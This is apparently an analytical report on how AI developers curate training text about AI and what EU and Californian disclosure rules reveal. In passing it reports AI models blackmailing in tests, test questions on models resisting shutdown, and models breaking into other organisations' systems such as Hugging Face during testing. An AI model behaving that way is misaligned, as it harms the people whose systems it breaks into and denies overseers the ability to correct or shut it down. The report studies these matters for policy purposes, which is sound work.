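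OpenAI's blackmail result agrees with Anthropic's, but its overall findings are much less encouraging. Later training might explain the difference, since Anthropic followed training on its documents with reinforcement learning for harmlessness and OpenAI did not. The documents might also explain it, since Anthropic's describe a particular model and the principles it should follow, while OpenAI's are fictional scenarios about AI systems in general. Neither company tested these explanations against each other. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Anthropic reported large effects with a collection of similar size.

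OpenAI's account gives all five facts for its research models: that it added text about AI, the direction of that text, the amount, the type of model and the training stage. The account does not show that OpenAI trains its products this way. The company described the results as preliminary and largely negative, which makes it less likely to use this collection immediately.

But OpenAI said it remained interested in shaping what models expect of AI before reinforcement learning, and suggested trying other kinds of text, including material about a model's written specification. It chose midtraining for the study partly because companies are more likely to adopt a change there than in pretraining. This gives reason to ask whether later models received such training, but it doesn't show that they did.

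OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra six months later, but the summary's mention of synthetic data for "safety" is too general to settle the question. Together, the March study and this summary provide no evidence on whether text about AI was the target for this released model, or on its direction and amount. The summaries from Google, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI also neither confirm nor exclude such training.

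### Do the forms leave out other kinds of selection too?

The forms also omit other choices about what a model should learn. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, describe adding software tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the exercises that train Claude to refuse harmful requests, even though the tools were of no use in the exercises. The model then improved faster on tests of misconduct. The change did not involve stories about AI, and a provider could summarise it in a sentence without revealing the exercises.

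Anthropic's form for Opus 5 covers all such material with the phrase "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". This form also came after the research account, so the same changes probably apply, though this isn't certain. The entry is no more specific about exercises in refusing requests than about documents on the constitution.

*Claude Opus 5: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the model's weaker performance on cyberattacks and biological threats partly to Anthropic's avoidance of relevant training. If that is right, Anthropic limited what the model learned about these subjects because they are dangerous. Anthropic does not mention this choice in its European form. The template's section on removed content covers illegal material, and much writing about computer security or biology is legal.

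This comparison is weaker than the one with the constitution because it rests on a commentator's account, and "avoiding relevant training" could mean leaving out practice exercises rather than filtering documents. Anthropic says in the Sonnet 5 system card that the model's cyber skills probably come from its general abilities rather than targeted training, but that statement concerns a different model and doesn't establish that Anthropic removed any text.

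The forms are more informative where the template asks about a source. Johnston complained that Anthropic's Californian document didn't mention the printed books that the company had bought to scan. Anthropic does disclose this source in its European form for Opus 5. In the field for sources that don't fit elsewhere, it says that part of its data comes from "acquired physical texts". The answer is one sentence long and gives no titles or quantities.

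Developers also disclose particular training data when it affects how readers should interpret a result. In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic corrected its description of the data it used from ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. It had trained on both the public training puzzles and the public test puzzles, not just the training puzzles.

The pattern suggests that the filings leave out how developers select text by content in general, not only how they select text about AI. It isn't evidence that developers treat AI as an unusually sensitive subject.

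The form for GPT-6 Astra contains one useful exception. Under other sources of data, OpenAI says it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real-world knowledge work, so that its models would be better at helping with such tasks. The entry identifies the subject of the added data and the reason for adding it, but does not name the professionals or describe their examples in detail.

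## What can regulators see that the public cannot?

Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act also requires providers to document their training data for regulators, in confidence and in more detail. This documentation, whose contents are listed in Annex XI, covers how a provider selected its text, which the public summaries largely leave out. Providers don't file it routinely, but keep it ready and give it to the AI Office on request.

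### The wording of Annex XI

The key passage is point 2(c), which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces on its website. It requires providers to give information on the data used for training, testing and validation, including "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)". They must also give the number of data points, "their scope and main characteristics" and "how the data was obtained and selected". The rest of the point covers measures for detecting unsuitable data sources and identifiable biases.

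Providers have some room to write less. *Annex XI*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, qualifies point 2(c) with "where applicable", and its opening line requires information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

Under point 2(b), providers describe their key design choices in training, the reasons for them, and what the model is "designed to optimise for". Adding stories about well-behaved AI to improve a model's conduct is a design choice, but a provider could argue that it isn't a key one and so leave it out.

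Companies that build products on a model, known as downstream providers, receive a shorter account under Annex XII. The data item in the European Commission's *Annex 12* ends with "curation methodologies" and doesn't mention how the model's provider selected the data.

Providers of free and open-source models that meet certain conditions do not have to provide either account unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Swiss institute behind Apertus, which publishes filters that researchers can test, may therefore have to give regulators less documentation than OpenAI does.

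### Who sees which field

The Model Documentation Form turns the requirements of the two annexes into fields to fill in. It is part of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts wrote. Providers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must do so another way. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

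The table lists the fields relevant to data selection. National authorities are the bodies in each member state that supervise products built on the models.

| Field | What the provider describes | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type and provenance | Modalities and kinds of source, with a box for synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How data was obtained and selected | Methods of selection; models and methods used to generate synthetic data | Yes | Yes | No |
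| Number of data points | Size of the training, testing and validation data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Scope and main characteristics | Subject areas, geography, languages | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data curation methodologies | Cleaning, normalisation and augmentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unsuitable data sources | Methods of detecting them, given the model's intended uses | Yes | Yes | No |
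| Identifiable biases | Methods of addressing them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training process | Main stages, key design choices, what the model is optimised for | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decision rationale | How and why the provider made the key choices | Yes | Yes | No |

A "yes" for the AI Office or national authorities means only that they may request the field. A request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary for the regulator's task at the time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Downstream providers receive their fields without asking and can request more if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations.

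Signatories must have the documentation ready when they release a model and keep earlier versions until ten years after release. The AI Office could compare the versions from before and after a change in the training data, even if the public summary's wording stayed the same.

### What an honest form would show

The imaginary provider from the European example removed text hostile to AI and added text about well-behaved AI, but its public summary barely changed. The next table shows what the AI Office would learn if the provider completed the confidential form honestly but volunteered nothing more.

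| Fact | Model Documentation Form |
|---|---|
| Selection happened | Yes |
| Text about AI was the target | Probably, if the provider describes its methods specifically; no field requires it |
| Direction | Probably, on the same condition |
| Amount | No: only the size of the whole corpus |
| Model and training stage | Model; stage only if the provider links its data to the stages it describes |

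The field on selection is the main improvement over the public template, where providers describe their approach to selection only for large public datasets. This field also covers crawled, licensed and synthetic data. It includes the methods used to generate synthetic text, so a regulator could tell from a specific answer whether that text was stories about obedient robots or algebra problems.

The form recommends only 300 words for this field. A provider with dozens of filters and several synthetic collections could write that it "prompts language models to produce documents in varied genres", which describes the method but not what the documents are about.

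The field on unsuitable sources could also expose a stance-based filter. The public template's section on removed content covers only illegal material, but in this field illegal material is just one example of what may be unsuitable for a model's intended uses. The field resembles the question about "unwanted" content that the AI Office planned for the public template in January 2025 and then dropped. A provider that considers stories about murderous robots unsuitable for training an assistant would have something to report. The provider could object that the field concerns data *sources*, and that it deleted single pages from sources it otherwise found acceptable.

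The same filter might belong in the field for biases. A developer that removes pages because it thinks the web is too negative about AI is addressing what it sees as a bias in the data. A developer that removes them for another reason could leave the field blank.

The form reveals almost nothing about amounts. The provider's corpus grew from 15 trillion to 15.135 trillion tokens, but both round to 15 trillion at two significant figures.

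Downstream providers receive the least information about data curation, though they may have the greatest need for it. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own product may weaken good behaviour that the original developer instilled through synthetic documents. In the crew-assignment experiment by Baines and colleagues, a small number of contrary examples was enough to weaken such behaviour. The company receives only one descriptive field on data, which covers curation methodologies and gives the removal of advertisements as its example of cleaning.

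### Reports on the most capable models

Article 55 of the Act places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk, which are the most advanced models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Signatories to the code's safety chapter send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before releasing such a model, without waiting for a request.

In the report, the provider describes how it developed the model, including the training method and data, and how these differ from those of its other models on the market. OpenAI could use identical sentences in its public summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, but it would have to explain to the AI Office, at least at a high level, what had changed.

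The provider must also describe *all* the safety mitigations it has used, how they meet the code's standard, and their limitations. The code's first example of a mitigation is filtering training data that might give a model undesirable "propensities", meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways. This is very close to portrayal curation, since a developer that removes stories of deceitful AI to make its model less deceitful is filtering data to change a propensity. Training on synthetic documents about well-behaved AI fits another of the code's examples, which is changing the model's behaviour for safety.

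If Anthropic counts its documents on the constitution as a safety mitigation, it should therefore have told the AI Office more about them than it told the public. It would be odd not to count them as one, since Kutasov and colleagues present them as a remedy for misconduct such as blackmail. These reports are confidential under the code, so outsiders can't check what Anthropic disclosed.

This route depends on the developer's motive. If a company deletes articles about its own accidents so that its assistant speaks well of it, the deletion isn't a safety mitigation, and the company could cover it in the report with a general description of the training data. The code also doesn't expressly require developers to report how much text they removed or added.

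### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request information and documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million.

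Article 91 is the most useful for finding out how developers curate portrayals of AI. It lets regulators request the documentation and any additional information needed to assess compliance, which could include a filter's keyword list or the prompts for synthetic stories. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a provider risks a fine if it ignores a request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. This gives providers more reason to be candid than they have in the public summary, because the AI Office can follow up a vague answer with a precise question.

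Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) contains the detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026. The Office's access may include source code, the model's weights (its learned parameters) and the infrastructure it runs on. The Office may demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more, and can require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider can't watch the tests.

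The rules don't include training data in their examples of what regulators can access. Testing the finished model would be a poor substitute for inspecting the data, because the results can mislead regulators about which way the data was curated, as in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

The AI Office has said it will check whether a provider has completed the template correctly but won't assess the training data work by work, according to Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* also says there will be no "content-level audits", but notes that the Commission can act on complaints or on alerts from its scientific panel of independent experts.

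Recital 108 of the EU AI Act rules out a work-by-work assessment specifically for copyright compliance. This limit matters little for checking whether a provider filtered text by how it portrays AI, because the AI Office wouldn't need to read every document. The selection rule and a count of documents before and after the filter would be enough to show what kind of text the provider removed, whether the filter favored positive or negative portrayals, and how much it removed.

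### How much could reach the public?

Article 78 requires regulators to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A routine request would therefore inform the AI Office and nobody else.

A formal case that might end in a fine could reveal a little more. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted version of its documents and briefly describe what it blacked out. If the company doesn't respond, the Commission may assume the documents contain nothing confidential. The Commission may also disclose confidential information if there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission has to issue a reasoned decision and then wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

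The code also encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of their documentation. A provider could publish its 300 words on data selection without revealing thresholds or classifiers.

### Does the AI Office have grounds to ask about portrayals of AI?

The AI Office's simplest ground for asking how a provider selected its data is the documentation duty in Annex XI, which covers data selection and doesn't require the Office to suspect any harm. If the provider answered "we filter for quality and safety", the Office could reasonably ask whether these filters treat text about AI differently from other text. It could ask the same question to check the public summary, at least where the provider used only part of a large public dataset.

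Regulators can also seek information on the ground of systemic risk, but only about the most capable models. The European Commission's list of large-scale risks includes loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Many of Tice and colleagues' test questions are about this, including whether a system would avoid being shut down. If training text can change a model's answers, a regulator assessing the risk has good reason to ask about that text. OpenAI's weaker results make it less clear that the text matters much in large commercial models. But a provider that credits its model's good conduct partly to such text makes the text relevant to the assessment.

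The case based on manipulation is harder to make. A widely used assistant that always played down the dangers of AI might influence public opinion on AI regulation, but the experiments measured how models behave, not whether they change people's minds. A mild tone on job losses also probably falls well short of harmful manipulation.

The AI Office may have no grounds to object to how a provider filters text about AI, even where it has grounds to ask about it. The Act doesn't require training data to portray AI neutrally. If a provider openly documented that it had removed criticism of AI companies, and this created no systemic risk, the AI Office could not make the provider restore it. The Office could act if the provider left the filter out of its documentation or misdescribed it.

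### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office's first known inquiry concerned the public summaries. On 7 August 2026, the news outlet Euractiv published *AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures*, which covered the AI Accountability Lab's grades and quoted providers and the AI Office. The Lab later cited Euractiv as reporting that the AI Office was investigating whether providers had met their duty to publish summaries.

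The AI Office's first formal requests for information followed on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) gives the same date. Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. Borak wrote that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

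Accounts differ on who received which questions. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It required them to supply summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) instead puts the total for both subjects at more than 30 companies. Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

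If Mondaq is right, the AI Office sent its questions about training data to companies that had published no summary, rather than to those whose summaries were uninformative. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests. Both had already published summaries, and the requests came after their models attacked other organisations' systems during tests, so the requests probably concerned safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said that the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity. None of these accounts suggests that the AI Office asked how providers select text about AI.

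The pressure seems to have produced more summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's count roughly doubled between 7 August and 2 December. In August the Lab knew of only one Chinese provider with a summary, MiniMax. By December it also listed summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Providers may have started some of these before the requests. The new summaries are not noticeably more detailed than the earlier ones, and the Lab gave DeepSeek's a D+ for both transparency and usefulness.

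In October the European Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Arab48 noted that the requests alone did not establish any breach. By early December the AI Office did not appear to have fined a provider or opened a formal case over training data. It also cannot yet act on many older models, because providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

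The AI Office relies heavily on others to alert it to problems. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. An unannounced change to a training corpus would be much harder to notice than a break-in.

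The Commission has opened three channels for reporting suspected breaches. Any person or company can complain, downstream providers can complain about the providers whose models they use, and people who work with AI providers can report violations confidentially. The confidential channel is the most promising for learning how developers curate text about AI, because an engineer who knew that a public summary described a filter based on a text's stance toward AI as "quality filtering" could tell the AI Office exactly what to request.

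### California

AB 2013 doesn't require developers to prepare fuller, confidential documentation for regulators, so the state sees the same web page as everyone else unless it opens an investigation. The law also specifies no penalty and no enforcing agency.

The most likely way to enforce California's training-data transparency law is through the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts allow claims under the unfair competition law for breaches of other statutes, even those with no penalty of their own. The Attorney General and some local prosecutors can seek a court order and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer's total penalty would depend on how violations are counted. One violation for a missing document would cost a large company almost nothing, but one for each Californian user could be very expensive.

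Private individuals can also sue, but only if they lost money or property because of the practice. A subscriber might claim that they would not have paid for an assistant if they had known how its developer chose the training text. But they would have to show that the law required the developer to disclose this, which is doubtful for most ways of selecting text by how it portrays AI.

A prosecutor would have the clearest case against a developer that published nothing or left out one of the twelve items. A case over a vague statement of purpose, such as OpenAI's "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models", would depend on how much detail a "high-level summary" needs. The Attorney General is defending the law against xAI's challenge but does not appear to have brought a public enforcement case.

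Several state measures on auditing, including California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315, could eventually give outsiders another way to learn how developers curate training data. These bills concern independent checks on AI developers and the people who carry them out, rather than descriptions of training data. An auditor would probably examine data selection only where a developer relied on it as a safety measure, for example by claiming that filtering text had made its model less deceptive. Auditors would be unlikely to examine a filter with a purely commercial purpose.

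## Can outsiders detect the curation without being told?

Thin disclosures would matter less if researchers could detect for themselves how developers curate text about AI. They mostly can when a model is fully open, because its developer publishes the training data and filtering code. For closed models, researchers can sometimes show that a model learned from a certain kind of text, but they can rarely show how the developer selected it.

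### Measuring portrayal in an open corpus

Nobody appears to have published a count of favourable and unfavourable text about AI in the training corpora of fully open models such as Olmo 3, the Swiss institute's Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. The closest figure is the 9.30% of pretraining documents that Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged, but the blocklist doesn't measure stance. They chose its terms to catch all 230 documents about hostile AI or similar beings in a hand-labelled set of 529, while flagging less than 10% of the corpus, so the result partly reflects that ceiling. One of the most frequent triggers was "transformers", which can mean electrical equipment as well as a type of neural network.

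Research on political text offers a better model. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew random samples from several open corpora and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Of 473,837 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining mix, 3.84% leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. A similar study of text about AI would take four steps.

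Researchers would begin by finding the documents about AI. The search terms in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how newspapers and Twitter users discuss AI, include "artificial intelligence", "autonomous vehicle", "chatbot" and "big data". A list this broad also catches text on other subjects, so a classifier would have to check the hits. Even a good classifier is less reliable when the subject is rare. If 2% of a corpus is about AI and the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of everything else, about a third of the documents it accepts will be off-topic.

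Next they would classify stance, judging separately whether the writer approves of AI and whether the AI in the text behaves well. A glowing review of a film about a murderous robot would score differently on each. People also need to label some documents by hand to check the classifier, and they will not always agree. When two annotators judged the political stance of 200 training documents for Ceron and colleagues, their agreement averaged 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

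The third step is to run the developer's published filters and compare the documents before and after each one. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports such a test with pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of generated text. The researchers reconstructed the filters for FineWeb, a public web corpus, and 3.0% of the maze pages passed. Two of the crawls used to build the real FineWeb had captured 36 maze pages, and the researchers found one in the part of the corpus drawn from those crawls. That fits the predicted rate, although a single page is weak confirmation.

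The last step is to apply the developer's mixing weights, which can change the balance of text about AI even if no filter affects that text.

### An invented example, with errors

Suppose a sample contains 20,000 documents about AI, of which 6,000 are hostile to it. A filter removes half of the hostile documents and a tenth of the others. The researchers' classifier labels 80% of the hostile documents and 10% of the others as hostile.

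| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about AI | 20,000 | 15,600 |
| Actually hostile | 6,000 (30%) | 3,000 (19.2%) |
| Hostile according to the classifier | 6,200 (31%) | 3,660 (23.5%) |

The true share of hostile text fell by almost 11 percentage points, but the share measured by the classifier fell by only 7.5. Researchers who know the classifier's error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false-positive rate from the measured share, then dividing by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For the first column, that gives (31% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%), or 30%.

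The correction fails if the error rates change between the two columns. Suppose the filter left the hostile share at 30% but removed crude rants and kept subtle essays, so that the classifier recognised only 60% of the remaining hostile documents. The measured share would fall from 31% to 25% although the true share had not changed. This is a realistic worry because the classifiers that Ceron and colleagues used found 59% of left-leaning news articles but 81% of left-leaning documents from a training corpus. Researchers should label samples by hand from both the unfiltered and the filtered text.

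The weights can then matter as much as the filter. Suppose the 3,000 remaining hostile documents are 2,000 pieces of social commentary and 1,000 technology pages, and the other 12,600 documents are 2,600 pieces of commentary and 10,000 technology pages. If the developer halves the weight of commentary and doubles the weight of technology pages, the hostile share drops from 19.2% to 12.3%.

None of these numbers would show that the developer had targeted text about AI, because a quality filter might remove angry writing on every subject. Researchers could check by repeating the measurement for another topic, such as banks. If hostile text about banks shrinks just as much, the filter probably responds to tone. With an open model, they can also read the filter's code.

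Sampling keeps the work manageable. If 2% of documents were about AI, a sample as large as the one from Olmo 3's pretraining mix would contain about 9,500 such documents. That is enough to estimate the share that are hostile to within about one percentage point, leaving aside classifier error. Results for one model would also partly apply to others, since Olmo 3 shares seven datasets with SmolLM3 and two large ones with Apertus.

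The political results suggest that ordinary filtering may not do much to change which way a corpus leans overall. The four pretraining and midtraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined took the same side on all eight policy issues, though some leaned more strongly than others. Post-training data contained less political text but was more one-sided. In the first post-training stage of Olmo 3, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about six to one, compared with less than two to one in pretraining. A study of text about AI could therefore miss the most slanted documents if it covered only the pretraining corpus.

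### Testing whether a closed model has seen a text

Researchers without access to the training data have to infer its contents from the model. Membership inference tests whether a model trained on a particular text. It usually relies on the probability the model assigns to each token, because training on a text raises the probability of its tokens. The tester needs either the model's weights or an interface that reports these probabilities, and a developer can withhold both.

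In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually well-controlled test of the method. They repeated the midtraining of Olmo 2 1B, a small earlier model, with one document from each of 7,814 pairs, chosen by coin flip. The documents in each pair were alike in source, length and difficulty. They compared the result with the Allen Institute's own run, which otherwise used the same data.

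The test caught only 3.8% of documents that appeared once in the training data, while wrongly flagging 1% of those that were excluded. Even that result required a near-identical comparison model, which no outsider would have. Methods without a comparison model did little better than guessing.

Repetition made detection much easier. For scientific papers, the share detected rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, though these figures are rough because each group of repeated papers had only about 100 pairs. An outsider would therefore be more likely to spot a favourable essay that a developer had repeated many times in the training data than a story that appeared once.

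Collections are also easier to detect than single documents. With the ideal comparison model, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With a public checkpoint from before midtraining as the comparison, the researchers needed 87 pairs. After post-training, 89% of the average effect remained. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks, reports that membership tests are much more effective on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones, so text from a late, small training stage may be the easiest to find.

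These tests are even harder to use for portrayal curation. A developer's synthetic stories are usually private, so outsiders have no copies to test. Deletion is also hard to confirm, because if a model shows no sign of having seen an essay hostile to AI, a filter may have removed the essay, the crawler may have missed it, or the test may have failed to detect it.

Similar texts also confuse the results. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, training a model on some scientific papers made others it had never seen more predictable, and this shift was nearly twice as large as the additional effect of including a paper. That makes it harder for an author to tell whether a company used her article. But someone studying how texts portray AI mainly wants to know whether the model trained on a certain kind of story, and could write new examples to test this. The idea is speculative, and it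 would still require a comparable model that had not trained on such stories.

### Estimating the mix

Another approach, used in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), is to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text from a model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Developers build a tokenizer by repeatedly merging frequent sequences of characters, so the order of the merges reveals which sequences were common. Even some closed models have public tokenizers, so that customers can estimate their costs. The method estimated that the text used to extend Llama 3's tokenizer was 48% non-English and 30% code.

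*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, also describes a method that uses a model's outputs. Both approaches give a rough profile of the training data by broad category, such as language or subject area. They are poorly suited to detecting stance, because an essay praising AI and one condemning it use much the same vocabulary. A tokenizer's training text may also differ from the model's. Developers normally fix the tokenizer before pretraining starts, so stories they add in midtraining don't affect it.

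### Asking models about AI

Outsiders can always ask a model questions. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested seven open-weight and four closed models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers asked the models for the top five investments, fields of study, careers and startup ideas, in 100 differently worded prompts that didn't mention AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place.

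Nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists, so the researchers also compared the models' salary estimates with official records. All 11 models erred in AI's favour. The models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11.0%, and for closely matched jobs outside AI by 3.5%. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10%, but the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid 2.7% more.

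This is good evidence that the models share a tendency, but only weak evidence of curation. When models from many developers lean the same way, a common cause such as enthusiastic writing on the web is at least as plausible as separate decisions to filter out criticism. The questions also concern AI's economic value, while Tice and colleagues measured something closer to whether a model expects an AI system to resist being shut down. A model could expect that and still be overly optimistic about AI salaries.

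Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including public discourse in the training data, instructions that tell a model it is an AI assistant, and post-training that rewards ambitious or agreeable answers, but their experiments don't distinguish between these. The researchers mention a separate study, still under review, of where models learn to recommend AI.

### Which stage produced the attitude?

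The same difficulty affects every test based on behaviour. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, describes three layers of control over a model: selecting its pretraining data, post-training it, and giving it instructions or filters while it runs. Any of these could produce a favourable answer about AI. A slant in the data might not be the developer's choice, because someone who manipulates a public dataset can influence every model trained on it.

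Researchers can partly remove the last layer by using a programming interface and supplying their own instructions. To remove post-training as well, they need the base model, which some developers release without its training data. They could give it the opening of a story in which an AI learns it will be shut down, and count how often the AI cooperates in the model's continuations. But a released base model may already include midtraining. Base models also follow instructions poorly, and in Ceron and colleagues' study they showed weaker and less consistent political stances than finished models.

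Tice and colleagues tested whether further training on unrelated material would weaken a finished model's post-training and reveal its earlier tendencies. After training on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models kept roughly the same misalignment rates they had after post-training and did not return to their earlier ones.

Experiments on open models can separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) finetuned two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets. They tested the four resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when its description gives the death rate instead of the survival rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, so pretraining appeared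 to be the main source of the biases.

Other traits have more mixed origins. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) traces how a model's choice of brand changes when it is asked for a recommendation rather than just a name. The shift was present in every base model and grew during a post-training stage that teaches models to prefer some answers over others. Ceron and colleagues found that political stances in the data and in the models correlated strongly at almost every stage they examined (0.88 on average). Because the data leaned the same way throughout, the correlation can't show which stage was responsible or prove that the data caused the models' stances.

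Outsiders therefore have no general rule for tracing a model's attitude to AI back to a training stage. New methods may make the stages even harder to distinguish. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes teaching a model its assistant character from the start of pretraining, rather than only in post-training. Two assistants could then give similar answers after very different training. Itzhak and colleagues' swapping experiment could help separate the causes, but it requires the pretrained weights and both sets of instruction data, which closed developers don't publish.

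### What a modest disclosure would add

Suppose a developer disclosed only that it had added stories about well-behaved AI to the midtraining of its new model but not its previous one. Researchers would know to compare the two models' predictions about how an AI will behave, rather than about what AI jobs pay. If the developer had released base models, researchers would also know to look for the difference there, since it should appear before post-training. The comparison would still be imperfect because the models would differ in other ways.

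Prior information also makes the same membership test more useful. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, if only 0.2% of the suspected documents had been in training, fewer than 1% of the test's flags would be correct. If half had been in training, 79% would be correct. A disclosure that narrows the search to one kind of document and one training stage could move researchers closer to the second case.

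A small sample of the text would help even more. The developer could publish 100 of its stories and 100 similar ones that it had written but left out of training. If it also gave researchers token probabilities and a checkpoint from before midtraining, they could run the collection test, which needed 87 pairs with such a checkpoint. That number comes from a one-billion-parameter model and might differ for a large commercial one. But the test would give outsiders some evidence of whether the developer's statement was true, without access to the rest of the corpus.

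## What would a more revealing rule have to ask, and could it stand?

A rule that revealed portrayal curation would have to ask developers directly whether they chose text for what it says. The question could be short:

> State whether you removed, kept, repeated, rewrote or generated training text based on its subject or the opinions or conduct it depicts. For each subject, say what you favoured or disfavoured, and give the amount of text affected to the nearest power of ten. Name the model and the stage of training.

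The draft doesn't mention AI. Developers name the subjects themselves, so the same field would cover text about medicine, religion or their own competitors.

The imaginary provider from the European example removed 15 billion tokens of text hostile to AI and added 150 billion tokens about well-behaved AI. It also had a trillion tokens of machine-written mathematics and code. Suppose it had removed a billion tokens of instructions for making weapons as well. For its Model A, it would fill in the field like this:

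| Subject | What we did | What we favoured or disfavoured | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Removed documents | Disfavoured text hostile to AI | 10 billion tokens | Pretraining |
| AI systems | Generated stories and articles | Favoured AI systems that behave well | 100 billion tokens | Midtraining |
| Weapons | Removed documents | Disfavoured instructions for making them | 1 billion tokens | Pretraining |
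| Mathematics and code | Generated problems and solutions | Favoured the subject as a whole | 1 trillion tokens | Pretraining |

The two rows on AI establish all five facts without identifying a website, a classifier or a prompt. The amounts are rough, since anything from about 32 billion to 316 billion tokens rounds to 100 billion, but they are far more precise than the size bands in the European template.

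The row on weapons would interest people who don't care how a model's training text portrays AI. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a briefing by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that without data transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has removed it.

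The draft sets no minimum amount of text. A threshold like the template's 3% would exempt the most effective curation in Tice and colleagues' experiment, which used less than a thousandth of the training text. It would be better to have developers report only the rules they wrote with a subject, opinion or kind of conduct in mind. They would then not have to report a filter for duplicate pages, however much text it removed.

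### How existing proposals compare

Most proposals for fuller disclosure concern where data came from. California's AB 412, introduced in 2025, would help copyright owners find out whether a developer had trained on their works. If developers answered article by article, a newspaper might notice that its critical reporting on AI was missing while its product reviews were included. That would be a useful clue, but only about one newspaper, and the articles could be missing for other reasons.

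A bill in Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for the most important models. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) write in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the bill covers where the data comes from, how developers train the models and whether they collect user data. The training category is broad enough for the Commission to ask how developers select data, though it wouldn't have to.

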